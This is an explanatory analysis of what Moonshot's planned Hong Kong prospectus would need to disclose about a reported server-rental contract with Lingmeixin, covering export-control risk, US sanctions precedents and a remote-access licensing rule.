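Hong Kong law requires a prospectus to contain enough information for a reasonable person to form a sound opinion of the shares and the company's finances. It must list important contracts from the previous two years, but only those outside the ordinary course of business. Moonshot could argue that renting servers is ordinary for an AI company, so its prospectus might not name Lingmeixin even if the contract is real. Moonshot would still have to describe serious risks to its business, and the exchange expects applicants to disclose exposure to foreign sanctions.

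What it should disclose depends on what happened in August:

- If the contract is still running, investors need to know that some of Moonshot's computing comes from servers that probably reached China unlawfully, and that using them may breach General Prohibition Ten.
- If Moonshot used the servers and then stopped, the supply problem is over but the legal risk remains.
- If somebody forged the contract, Moonshot has every reason to explain this in detail, because Bloomberg's report will otherwise follow it through the sale.

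A statement in the prospectus would be better evidence than the email to Bloomberg. Directors can face civil and criminal liability for false statements in a prospectus, and the listing's sponsors have to check the facts themselves. The sponsors can ask for the contract, payment records and the bank's confirmation. The prospectus would need to state plainly that Moonshot never contracted with Lingmeixin, because another sentence with "currently" in it would leave the question open.

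The direct financial risk is small. The 345.6 million yuan in the filings is about $52 million, or roughly 1 percent of the $5 billion that Moonshot hopes to raise, and losing 256 chips would barely affect a company with about 20,000 others. Investors could lose much more if the US government used the filings as a reason to act against Moonshot itself. Being on the Entity List does not necessarily stop a company from going public. The Chinese AI company Zhipu did so in Hong Kong in January 2026 while on the list. A ban on American investment is more disruptive. After the US Treasury imposed one on SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, in December 2021, SenseTime had to postpone its share sale and exclude American investors.

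The remote-access rule is probably a bigger danger to Moonshot's business than the Qingyang contract. Its suppliers abroad may need licences by 17 February 2027, midway through the quarter when Moonshot plans to list. Without those licences, Moonshot could lose foreign capacity just as it is selling shares on the promise of a larger model. The prospectus should therefore state how much of Moonshot's computing comes from abroad, how much comes from Nvidia chips inside China, and what proof the company has that those chips arrived lawfully.
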